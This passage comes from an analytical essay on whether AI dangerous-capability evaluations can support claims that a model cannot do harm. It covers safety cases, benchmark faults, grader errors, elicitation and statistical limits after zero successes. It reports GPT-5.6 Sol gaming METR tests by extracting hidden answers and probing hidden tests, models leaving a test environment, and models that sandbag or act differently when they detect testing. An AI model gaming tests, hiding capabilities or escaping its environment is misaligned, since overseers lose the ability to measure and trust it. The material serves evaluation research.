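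ImageNet also shows how much scores can change on new data. When researchers rebuilt the test using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore narrow the claim about ImageNet from absolute error rates to rankings. A developer could likewise claim only that its model is worse at hacking than a rival's. But a claim that a model cannot do something is about absolute performance, so it has to rely on absolute scores, which transferred badly to the rebuilt test.

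### From failure to inability

Sociologists have also had to ask whether widespread failure shows that something is impossible. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, including school grades, material hardship in their household and layoffs. They used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs.

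If 160 teams all predict an outcome badly, perhaps nobody could predict it well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* calls this a predictability inference and gives two conditions for it. First, the models must be varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to the best predictor that the available information allows. Second, the poor results must not be due to missing information or a badly defined outcome.

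The challenge met these conditions only in part. The teams used all the main methods of the time, but the survey recorded 12,942 features for only 4,242 families, which is little data for so many possible patterns. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on children whose grades the models had predicted badly. One child with better grades than predicted had strong support from people outside her immediate family, and the survey had not recorded that support. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict from the data researchers typically have, but they don't accept the stronger conclusion that these outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

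A claim that a model cannot do something needs counterparts to both conditions. Testers have to try varied prompts, tools and kinds of further training, with enough computation for each to work, and they must include everything an attacker would supply. The ten runs are weak evidence by this standard because they amount to one entry in the challenge, submitted ten times, although the two weeks of work on practice networks add some variety.

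The inability inference is harder to defend than the sociologists' inference for two reasons. The survey data were fixed, so there was a best predictor for the teams to approach, whereas an attacker can keep adding tools, information and training, each of which may raise the limit of what the model can do. The teams in the challenge also wanted to succeed, while a developer who hopes to release a model has reason to be content when the model fails.

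Testers have one advantage over attackers, according to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). They can use a version of the model that has had no safety training, and can train it further for the task, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. Testers then don't need to find the limit of what the model can do, as long as they get more out of it than attackers will. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify an inability claim about misuse in this way. When the worry is that a model will cause harm of its own accord, there are no attackers to outdo, so testers have to get close to the model's true limit, even though the model might deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption that testers have done so.

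### Whether failing the exercise means failing the attack

Kane distinguishes the tasks that a test could reasonably have included from the wider range of situations that people care about. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) explains the distinction for school exams, where the syllabus determines which tasks an exam could have included. In the hacking exercise, the developer's rules for generating networks determine the possible tasks. Generalization extends the result to other networks that those rules could generate, and extrapolation extends it further to the networks of real companies.

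*The Benchmarking Epistemology* divides this step into two inferences, extrapolation and conceptualization. Extrapolation connects one benchmark with others. It requires that related tests give similar results and that the scores are informative about what other scoring methods would show. Conceptualization connects benchmarks with the task in general. It requires that the test captures the essentials of the task, that the data represent the range of cases, and that the score reflects success. The developer could support extrapolation by running the model on other people's attack exercises, but for conceptualization it would mostly have to argue from knowledge of how attacks on small companies work.

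A claim that a model cannot do a dangerous task needs more than a test that resembles the task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failing a proxy task rules out the dangerous task only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. For example, failing to break into a web server would show that a model cannot attack small companies only if every such attack required that step. An attacker can also log in with a password leaked from another website, or trick an employee into revealing one, so a model that fails the web server test could still use either method.

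Suppose the model never breaks into a web server but can log in with leaked passwords at one small company in ten. It scores 0% on the developer's exercise, which tests it on one network. But if each company's chance of being breached is independent, an attacker who directs the model at 50 such companies has a 99.5% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9^50).

A proxy may predict a capability well on average without being necessary for it. Models that pass the exercise may break into far more companies than models that fail it, so a tester could reasonably treat a pass as a warning. But a model could still fail the exercise and break into a company with leaked passwords.

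The exercise can also be too hard. If the simulated firm monitors its network closely and most small firms don't, a model could fail the exercise but still succeed against most firms. To support a claim of inability, the exercise has to be at least as easy as the easiest real target the claim covers. A typical network is therefore the wrong choice for such a claim, and the consultant's judgement in the table is weaker backing than it looks.

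One way to repair the argument is to find a step that every route shares and test it separately, after completing all the earlier steps for the model. For example, anyone who wants the client records has to find and copy them, however they got in. But a capable model will probably pass that test, because copying files is easy. Steps that all routes share are likely to be easy, while the difficult steps are specific to particular routes. The tasks that are easiest to show are necessary may therefore be the ones that models pass. The alternative is to narrow the claim to "the model cannot get into such a network through an unpatched web server". That claim covers much less, but the exercise could support it.

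Barnett and Thiergart think proxy necessity could be justified for misuse if the testers understand the routes to harm as well as malicious people do. They are more doubtful about AI systems acting autonomously, which may find routes that no human would think of. This doubt applies even if a person chooses the target, because the developer's claim is about a model working unaided. The Hugging Face break-in adds to this doubt, because the models involved went outside the test environment for help.

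### The step to a decision

Even a sound claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability does not by itself justify releasing it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* takes three conditions for a decision rule from Kane. The rule must reflect the costs and benefits of acting on it, be fair to different groups, and have no worse effects on the wider system than alternative rules would.

In the example, the developer has to weigh the harm of delaying a release against the harm of wrongly releasing a model that can carry out attacks. Fairness matters because small companies without security staff would bear much of the risk, while the developer and its customers would get most of the benefit. A rule that allows release whenever a model fails a certain exercise also has a wider effect, because it gives developers a reason to prefer exercises that models fail. Schools similarly change what they teach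 in response to standardized exams.

### A safety case built from the top down

Kane's inferences start from the score. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often start from the claim when they write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a safety case for the claim that a model's hacking ability is too limited to pose an unacceptable risk. It divides broad claims into narrower ones until test results can support each directly.

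Their template first separates conventional cyber attacks from novel ones. Developers can't test a model on attacks that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the developer promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with some technical background but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

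The next step is to replace each risk model with proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues choose two sets of "capture the flag" challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. In these challenges, the model has to find text hidden in a computer system. Each set has a threshold based on how well people at different skill levels do. The claim fails if the model lifts the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

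The developer then chooses test settings, because a model may do better in one than in another. The model can work alone, work with some human oversight, or help a human volunteer. The bottom level contains the results for each setting and a claim that the testers did not underestimate the model, either through their own lack of effort or because the model concealed its ability.

At most steps, the template attaches a side-claim, which states what the step assumes and serves as a warrant. It often adds defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail and serve as rebuttals. For example, the side-claim for the proxy tasks is that the tasks and their thresholds are adequate. Goemans and colleagues count them as adequate only if failing both sets of challenges implies that the risk model is of no concern. As evidence, they suggest expert opinion and experiments with people. One defeater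 is that testers under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the AI model does badly.

The invented exercise fits this structure easily enough. The risk model is an unaided AI system attacking a small company for its client records, the proxy task is the simulated network, the setting is ten hours of work without human help, and the result is ten failures. To fill in the template, the developer would have to explain why this one network is an adequate proxy. But the template has no separate claim about the number of runs, so a developer could complete it without defending generalization.

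The template is weaker where it advises evaluating at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model which cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be worrying elsewhere. This assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models, which would be false of a model that writes expert code but mishandles a simple login page. The template also bases its thresholds on how much a model helps a human attacker and describes harmful autonomous action as speculative, which was reasonable in 2024. Since the Hugging Face break-in, a cyber safety case also has to cover what a model does by itself.

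Some of the side-claims have no supporting evidence. For example, the template assumes that lack of effort and concealment are the only important reasons for underestimating a model. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that completeness may be the core difficulty for safety cases in AI. They also note that their claims are either true or false, whereas a real developer would be more confident in some than in others.

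### Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart approached the same problem by asking what a developer must assume when it infers safety from poor test results. Their assumption about proxies concerns extrapolation, and their assumption about getting the model's best performance concerns the inability inference. A further assumption is that the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. This assumption supports the decision to release, because a model that cannot attack small companies might still be dangerous in a way nobody tested. In Goemans and colleagues' template, it corresponds to the side-claim about the choice of risk models.

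Barnett and Thiergart describe their list of three assumptions as incomplete, and they do not list scoring or generalization separately. A developer could therefore justify all three assumptions and still reach a wrong conclusion because a tool crashed or there were too few runs.

Barnett and Thiergart make further assumptions explicit for models that don't exist yet. Developers look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they see them. This works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor, which is the proxy condition applied to a model's development. The gap in computing power between the two abilities must also be large enough for testers to notice the precursor before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart think that no one can robustly justify assuming such a gap at present, because both abilities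 might emerge together.

They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and that development stop if outside experts find the justifications inadequate. The publication requirement follows fairly directly from their analysis, but stopping development has its own drawbacks. Someone could accept that the assumptions are unjustified and still prefer a different response, such as tighter security or a limited release.

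### When two sound studies do not combine

A developer who lacks evidence for one inference may take it from someone else's study. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that two well-supported inferences do not automatically make a well-supported chain. In one of its invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos from an AI research tool. Both findings may be right, but if the tool overlooks a decisive court case on 20% of requests and nobody checks for omissions, a fifth of the memos are still defective.

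Reynolds writes the principle as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Having evidence for inference C₁ and evidence for inference C₂ is not enough to justify making C₁ and then C₂. An evaluator can check whether two studies connect by comparing the end of the first with the start of the second on five points: the object studied, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

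Suppose our developer finds a study by a security firm. The firm gave hacking exercises to 200 junior testers and then had them attack real small companies, with permission. Nobody who had failed the exercises broke into a company's systems. This looks like the backing that the extrapolation step needs.

| Field | Where the developer's study ends | Where the security firm's study begins |
|---|---|---|
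| Object | The model with a fixed set of tools | Junior human testers |
| Population | Further runs on one simulated network | Attempts on eight training networks |
| Conditions | Ten hours, no contact with employees | Five days, with emails to employees allowed |
| Outcome | Whether the model copied the client records | Points for each completed step |
| Period | One release, tested in September 2026 | Testers hired between 2022 and 2024 |

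Nothing is wrong with either study, but they differ in every field, and each difference needs its own evidence, which Reynolds calls a bridge. The developer could remove some of the differences by rerunning the exercise for five days and awarding points. The difference in object is the hardest to bridge because a model's abilities can be much more uneven than a person's. A person who fails all the exercises probably lacks the general skill to attack a company in other ways, but a model that fails them may still have it.

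Two studies can also match in all five fields and still give a wrong answer when combined. Reynolds's example has one study that relates systems' benchmark scores to defects in their draft memos, and another that finds lawyers catch 90% of the defects. Let B be a system's benchmark result, D whether a draft has a defect, and Z whether the final memo has one. The combined prediction is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

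where the sum runs over the possible values d of the draft outcome. The formula requires the chance that a defect survives review for a system with that benchmark result. The review study supplies only an average over all systems, P(Z | D). Using the average is safe if, once the draft outcome is known, the benchmark result provides no further information about the final memo.

The average can mislead. Suppose two systems each write 100 drafts, and the high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts while the low-scoring one produces 90. Reviewers catch 90 of the 100 defects, so a reader who combined the studies would predict 1 defective memo from the high-scoring system and 9 from the other. But the high-scoring system mostly makes omissions, leaving out court cases, and reviewers find these hard to notice, so they catch only 5 of its 10 defects. The low-scoring system mostly invents citations,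 and they catch 85 of its 90. Each system ends up with 5 defective memos, so the high-scoring system has no advantage after review, despite its benchmark score.

One could object that Kane's method already covers this. Kane warned that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, and a complete interpretation/use argument would list the assumptions that connect each inference to the next. Reynolds agrees that Kane's framework can include these assumptions, but replies that the warning applies only to inferences that form a chain, and that studies by different organisations may not form one. He offers a procedure for checking whether they do. A single counterexample proves the principle, so it needs no data. Data would be needed to show that the procedure helps people find faults they would otherwise miss, and Reynolds demonstrates the procedure only on constructed results.

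Reynolds's comparison also includes a way to avoid inferring real-world success from the exercise. If enough small companies gave permission, the developer could have the model attack them and measure its success rate directly. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the new evidence supports the claim without the exercise. That evidence would not show that the exercise predicts real attacks, so the developer could not rely on the exercise alone for its next model.

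## Checking that the score shows the model's best performance

The developer of the hacking exercise recorded ten failures and wants to conclude that its model cannot attack a small company. That conclusion follows only if the failures are real and the testers got the model's best performance. Developers often assume both, but recent audits suggest that they shouldn't.

### Broken tasks and leaked answers

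SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, and the fix passes if it satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI made the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removing the faulty problems.

Many faults remained after that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the problem never mentioned. For example, one set of tests calls a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features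 that nobody had asked for.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that correctly fixed everything as described would score about 84% at most, unless it guessed what the tests required. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. Much of the slowdown could have come from the benchmark, though it might have looked as if the models were reaching their limit.

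Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning referred to a parameter from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem did not mention. OpenAI then had another model question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each could reproduce the original fix or the problem's exact wording for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

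OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in the year. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

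A reader cannot correct the scores by adding 30 points. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so they must pass at least a third of the broken ones, even if they solve every sound task (about 70% of the total). The audit may also have missed faults, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged.

Both audits concern public benchmarks that anyone can inspect. Fewer people check private tests of hacking or virology, so faults in those tests may last longer. A developer can guard against the worst faults by having a person try the task under the model's conditions. If an experienced engineer cannot get the client records out of the simulated network with the same tools, the model's ten failures are uninformative about its ability.

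### Graders and refusals

When no program can check an answer, evaluators often use a second language model to grade it. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing such a grader with human judgements on a representative sample of answers. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

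The sample has to show two separate error rates. Let p be the model's true success rate, s the share of real successes that the grader accepts, and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Then

recorded rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the grader accepts 90% of real successes and 5% of failures. A model that succeeds 80% of the time will get a recorded rate of 73%, which is close to the true rate. But a model that succeeds 2% of the time will get 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of its recorded successes will be false, even though the grader marks 95% of the answers correctly. Rare successes matter a lot in dangerous-capability work, so people should read every recorded success. They should also read a sample of the failures, because a grader may reject correct answers of a kind it was not set up to recognise.

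Refusals cause a different error, because a model that declines to discuss how to grow a virus gets the same zero as a model that does not know how. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the large developers, recommends checking whether low scores come from refusals and keeping test versions of the model that have weaker safety training, since even attackers with few resources can often get past a model's refusals. Evaluators can find explicit refusals by searching for stock phrases, but vague or thin answers are harder to classify. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science knows of no robust way to prevent unintended refusals and suggests reading the logs.

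The network also warns that a provider may serve a weakened copy of the model, such as one whose weights are stored at lower precision to save money. Testers can catch this by running a few test items and comparing the results with the developer's published scores.

### METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of scoring rule can affect a result more than the model's behavior does. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks. The set has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. From the results, METR estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

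GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had run with the same agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
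|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it could not cheat. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed every time, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded every time. Leaving them out assumes that the remaining attempts are representative, but here it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. The long tasks largely determine the task length at which the success rate falls to one half, so a few attempts can change the estimate a lot. The highest estimate, nearly seven working weeks, is also an extrapolation, because the longest tasks in the test take about a day.

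If cheating were the only problem, the model's ability without cheating would lie between the lowest and highest figures. Evaluators should count cheating as failure when they claim that the model can handle tasks of a certain length, but as success when they claim that it cannot, because an attempt that ended in a cheat is no evidence that the model would have failed without cheating. The test does not support an inability claim with a limit of 100 hours.

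METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon no longer supports it, so a critic would have to examine those other scores.

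Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would fix the problem better than any scoring rule. The network's guidance suggests cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment, and scanning transcripts for cheating. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators should also state plainly what is forbidden.

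### The levers of elicitation

Even with perfect scoring, a model may fail because the testers used it badly. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a checklist for elicitation. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques: improving prompts, providing tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, adding a scaffold (software that guides the model through repeated steps), and having several copies of the model criticise one another. According to AISI, such techniques can improve performance as much as increasing the computing power used for training five- to twentyfold.

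Testers can also train the model further. METR's (2024) minimum standard includes basic training in following instructions and using tools, room for written reasoning, and a way to manage long tasks. METR described these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

There is now better evidence, especially about the amount of computation a model may use on a task. Evaluators measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with token budgets far above the usual ones. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they told the models whether each answer was right.

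| Benchmark | Usual and tested budgets, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget, in points | Gain from repeated submission, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
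| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains from larger budgets on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The two columns cannot be added together, because a model that submits more answers also uses more tokens.

A reported gain also depends on the starting token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain on the same benchmarks because they started from the usual budgets, which were already large.

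Testers should give the model the same kind of feedback an attacker would have. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. An attacker who tries to break into a network usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked, so the higher figure is the better guide for hacking. Someone growing a virus may wait weeks for a result, so the lower figure may be the better guide for that work.

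Extra computation has greatly improved models' results in hacking tests. AISI and the company Irregular ran models on private hacking tasks with unusually large token budgets, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI later estimated the length of hacking task at which the newest models succeed 80% of the time as roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

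This happens partly because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a tight token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. A human expert would need about 20 hours to attack one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. The developer of the hacking exercise gave its model 10 hours per run, but a reader also needs to know how many tokens the model could use in that time.

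### Showing that more effort has stopped helping

If a model's success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the recorded score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining slope by comparing the score y at the largest budget tested (the cap) with the score at half that budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is the number of percentage points the score would gain from ten times the budget if each further doubling added as much as the last one. They call growth weak when g is below 1. Because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means the last doubling must have added less than 0.3 points.

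This rule is demanding because a single lucky attempt can decide whether the curve counts as flat. Each model tried each of the 71 hacking tasks in AISI's suite five times, for a total of 355 attempts per model. One extra success in the last doubling gives a g of 0.94, and two give 1.87. All ten models tested on the suite were still above the limit at 50 million tokens, so none of their scores can serve as a measure of the model's best performance.

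A flat curve doesn't prove that the score shows the model's best performance either. On the simulated network, two models' curves flattened, apparently for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5, the older model, seems to have got stuck early, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps. A limit on turns or working time can also make a curve look flat when the model could have used more tokens. And a flat curve is evidence only about the factor that the testers varied. On HealthBench, every model's curve was flat well before the largest budget, yet repeated submission still added 14.2 points.

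No developer can try every combination of settings, but it can provide a record of what the testers changed, in what order, and how much each change added. If the first five changes raised the success rate by 20 points and the next fifteen added nothing, the testers had probably run out of useful ideas, although somebody else might still have a better one. The network asks evaluators to keep such records, including the settings they discarded.

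It also asks evaluators to split the tasks. As a starting point, they use 70 to 80% to adjust prompts and settings, and keep the rest for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand. Otherwise they will choose the prompt that happened to do well on the reported tasks, and part of the apparent gain will be luck. In the hacking exercise, the engineers spent two weeks making adjustments on separate practice networks, which satisfies this rule. But the developer gave no record of whether their later changes were still helping.

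### Underperformance and evaluation awareness

All of this assumes that better prompts and tools lead to better results. That assumption may fail if a model conceals what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. This can happen without a plan on the model's part. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could cause it by accident, for example if a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge only suppresses it. A malicious developer could also train a model to fail tests.

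A model that underperforms only in tests must detect some sign that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and recent models have it to some degree. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a study by Needham and colleagues in which frontier models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use substantially better than chance. It also cites work by Nguyen and colleagues, who used simple classifiers called linear probes to detect the difference in a model's internal activity.

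It is less clear whether this recognition changes what models do, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff edited the written reasoning of models with public weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and found that remarks about being tested had little effect on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. In another study, researchers trained models on documents describing how evaluations work, and the models then scored as safer without mentioning a test.

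These studies mostly measure how safely models behave, and none of them found a model hiding a dangerous skill. They still matter for capability scores, because a model that refuses more often when tested will look less capable if the evaluator counts refusals as failures.

Evaluators usually look for awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The network advises reporting any such remarks alongside the score, but warns that their absence does not rule out awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how researchers study awareness that a model doesn't mention. They use a test model that adds type hints, which are small notes in code, when it takes a task to be an evaluation. They can then look for runs in which the hints appear but the reasoning never mentions a test. This method works only because the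 researchers know in advance that the hints indicate awareness.

### Hiding a capability to see whether testers find it

Knowing the answer in advance also allows a more direct check on the testers. Researchers take a model that can do a task and train it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They give the model, without the password, to evaluators who don't know which models have a hidden ability, and see how much of it the evaluators recover. If the model scores L without the password, P with it, and E after the evaluators have done their work, the share recovered is

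R = (E − L) / (P − L)

If a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks without the password and 60% with it, evaluators who raise its score to 56% without the password have recovered 90% of the hidden performance (36 of 40 percentage points). The researchers should also include some ordinary models, because evaluators who suspect every model will catch all the ones hiding their ability without showing that they can tell them from ordinary ones.

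Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran the fullest published exercise of this kind as a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, two that underperformed and three that did not. It also gave some of them harmless quirks, such as using double negatives, to mislead the blue team. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but was not allowed to train them. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly identifying all three of the others as underperforming. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

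To score capability, though, a tester only needs to know how well a model can do, not whether it was hiding something. The results on that question were much better. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored every underperforming model to full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the blue team could not treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging.

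That is encouraging for tests that have correct demonstrations to train on. But training the models on demonstrations of other tasks, where they were not underperforming, did not recover the hidden ability. A developer who trains a model only on harmless stand-in tasks may therefore fail to bring out an ability that the model hides on the dangerous one. For the most dangerous tasks, a correct demonstration may be too hazardous to write, or nobody may know how to write one.

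The check was also limited because both underperforming models came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike a long attack on a network. Taylor and colleagues think that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform without being deliberately trained to. They had only ten test models and one blue team, so they could not estimate how often such methods succeed. A developer could still run the same check on its own evaluation. If its testers cannot recover an ability that someone deliberately hid, their failure to find a dangerous ability in a new model is little evidence that the model lacks it.

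### Whether any test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen its best performance. A new prompt, tool or round of training might succeed where everything else failed. Their main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of software flaws of a common type. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A model might also learn a missing skill from material in its prompt, so even failure at every component of a task would not show that the model cannot do the task.

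No finite set of tests can exclude the possibility that a better method would reveal the ability. Ten failed runs with one prompt are not, on their own, strong evidence that a model lacks it. Failure is stronger evidence when testers who have shown that they can recover hidden abilities have spent months trying varied methods, and none has raised the model's success rate.

For misuse, as Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle, the testers only have to get more out of the model than attackers will. Let c(m) be the model's success rate when somebody uses it with method m, and let A be the set of methods that a stated attacker could use during the stated period. If T is the set of methods that the testers tried, and r is the limit in the claim, the developer needs

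max c(m) over A ≤ max c(m) over T < r

So T needs to include only one method that works at least as well as the attacker's best. A good way to start showing that it does is to consider how much the attacker could spend. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing the amount of effort on what realistic adversaries would invest. AISI's hacking runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Almost any attacker could pay for many such runs, so a test that stops at 2.5 million tokens doesn't cover even an amateur. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls as the budget for each run grows, then rises again as the model spends tokens on hopeless attempts. An attacker short of money would stop at the budget where the cost per success is lowest, but a government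 might pay for larger runs.

The argument can fail in several ways. If attackers steal the model's weights, they can train the model as freely as the testers did, so the claim depends on the company's security. Barnett and Thiergart think determined states could probably steal them. Publishing the weights gives attackers the same freedom immediately. Attackers' methods also improve after release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin or giving the result an expiry date. Finally, people outside a government know little about what its hackers can do, so a bound on what an amateur could get from the model is far easier to defend than a bound on what a state could get.

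In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations were missing important capabilities. Later evidence on hacking mostly supports their view, since every model on AISI's suite was still improving when it reached its token limit.

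## How many failed attempts support a claim of inability

Suppose the developer has fixed the scoring and elicitation faults in its hacking exercise, and its model still fails all ten runs. Even if the runs were independent, ten failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. The same calculation gives the number of failures needed to support a stronger claim.

### The upper limit after zero successes

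Let p be the model's chance of success on each attempt. Assume for now that p never changes and that the attempts are independent. The chance of failing n times in a row is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26%. A model with a higher success rate would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time, so the developer can reject higher rates but not lower ones. For a large number of failures n, the limit is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

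| Failures with no success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes about ten times as many failures.

Few reports of failure include such a limit, but *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, gives upper limits of 18.1% for a set of 15 trials and 31.2% for a set of 8. It states that the true limits are higher because trials of the same model used the same prompt on the same occasion.

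A short run of failures is weak evidence of inability. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. It cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at such attacks, because the model had got stuck on the sections involving ordinary office computers. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version may well be more capable. But if the earlier version had failed ten attempts and the two were equally capable, all three successes would still fall among the newer version's attempts about one time in ten.

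### How many tries an attacker gets

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). It is no coincidence that this is almost the number of failures a tester needs to rule out 1%, because both numbers come from the same formula. If a tester has seen n failures and an attacker will make N attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once could be as high as

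1 − 0.05^(N/n)

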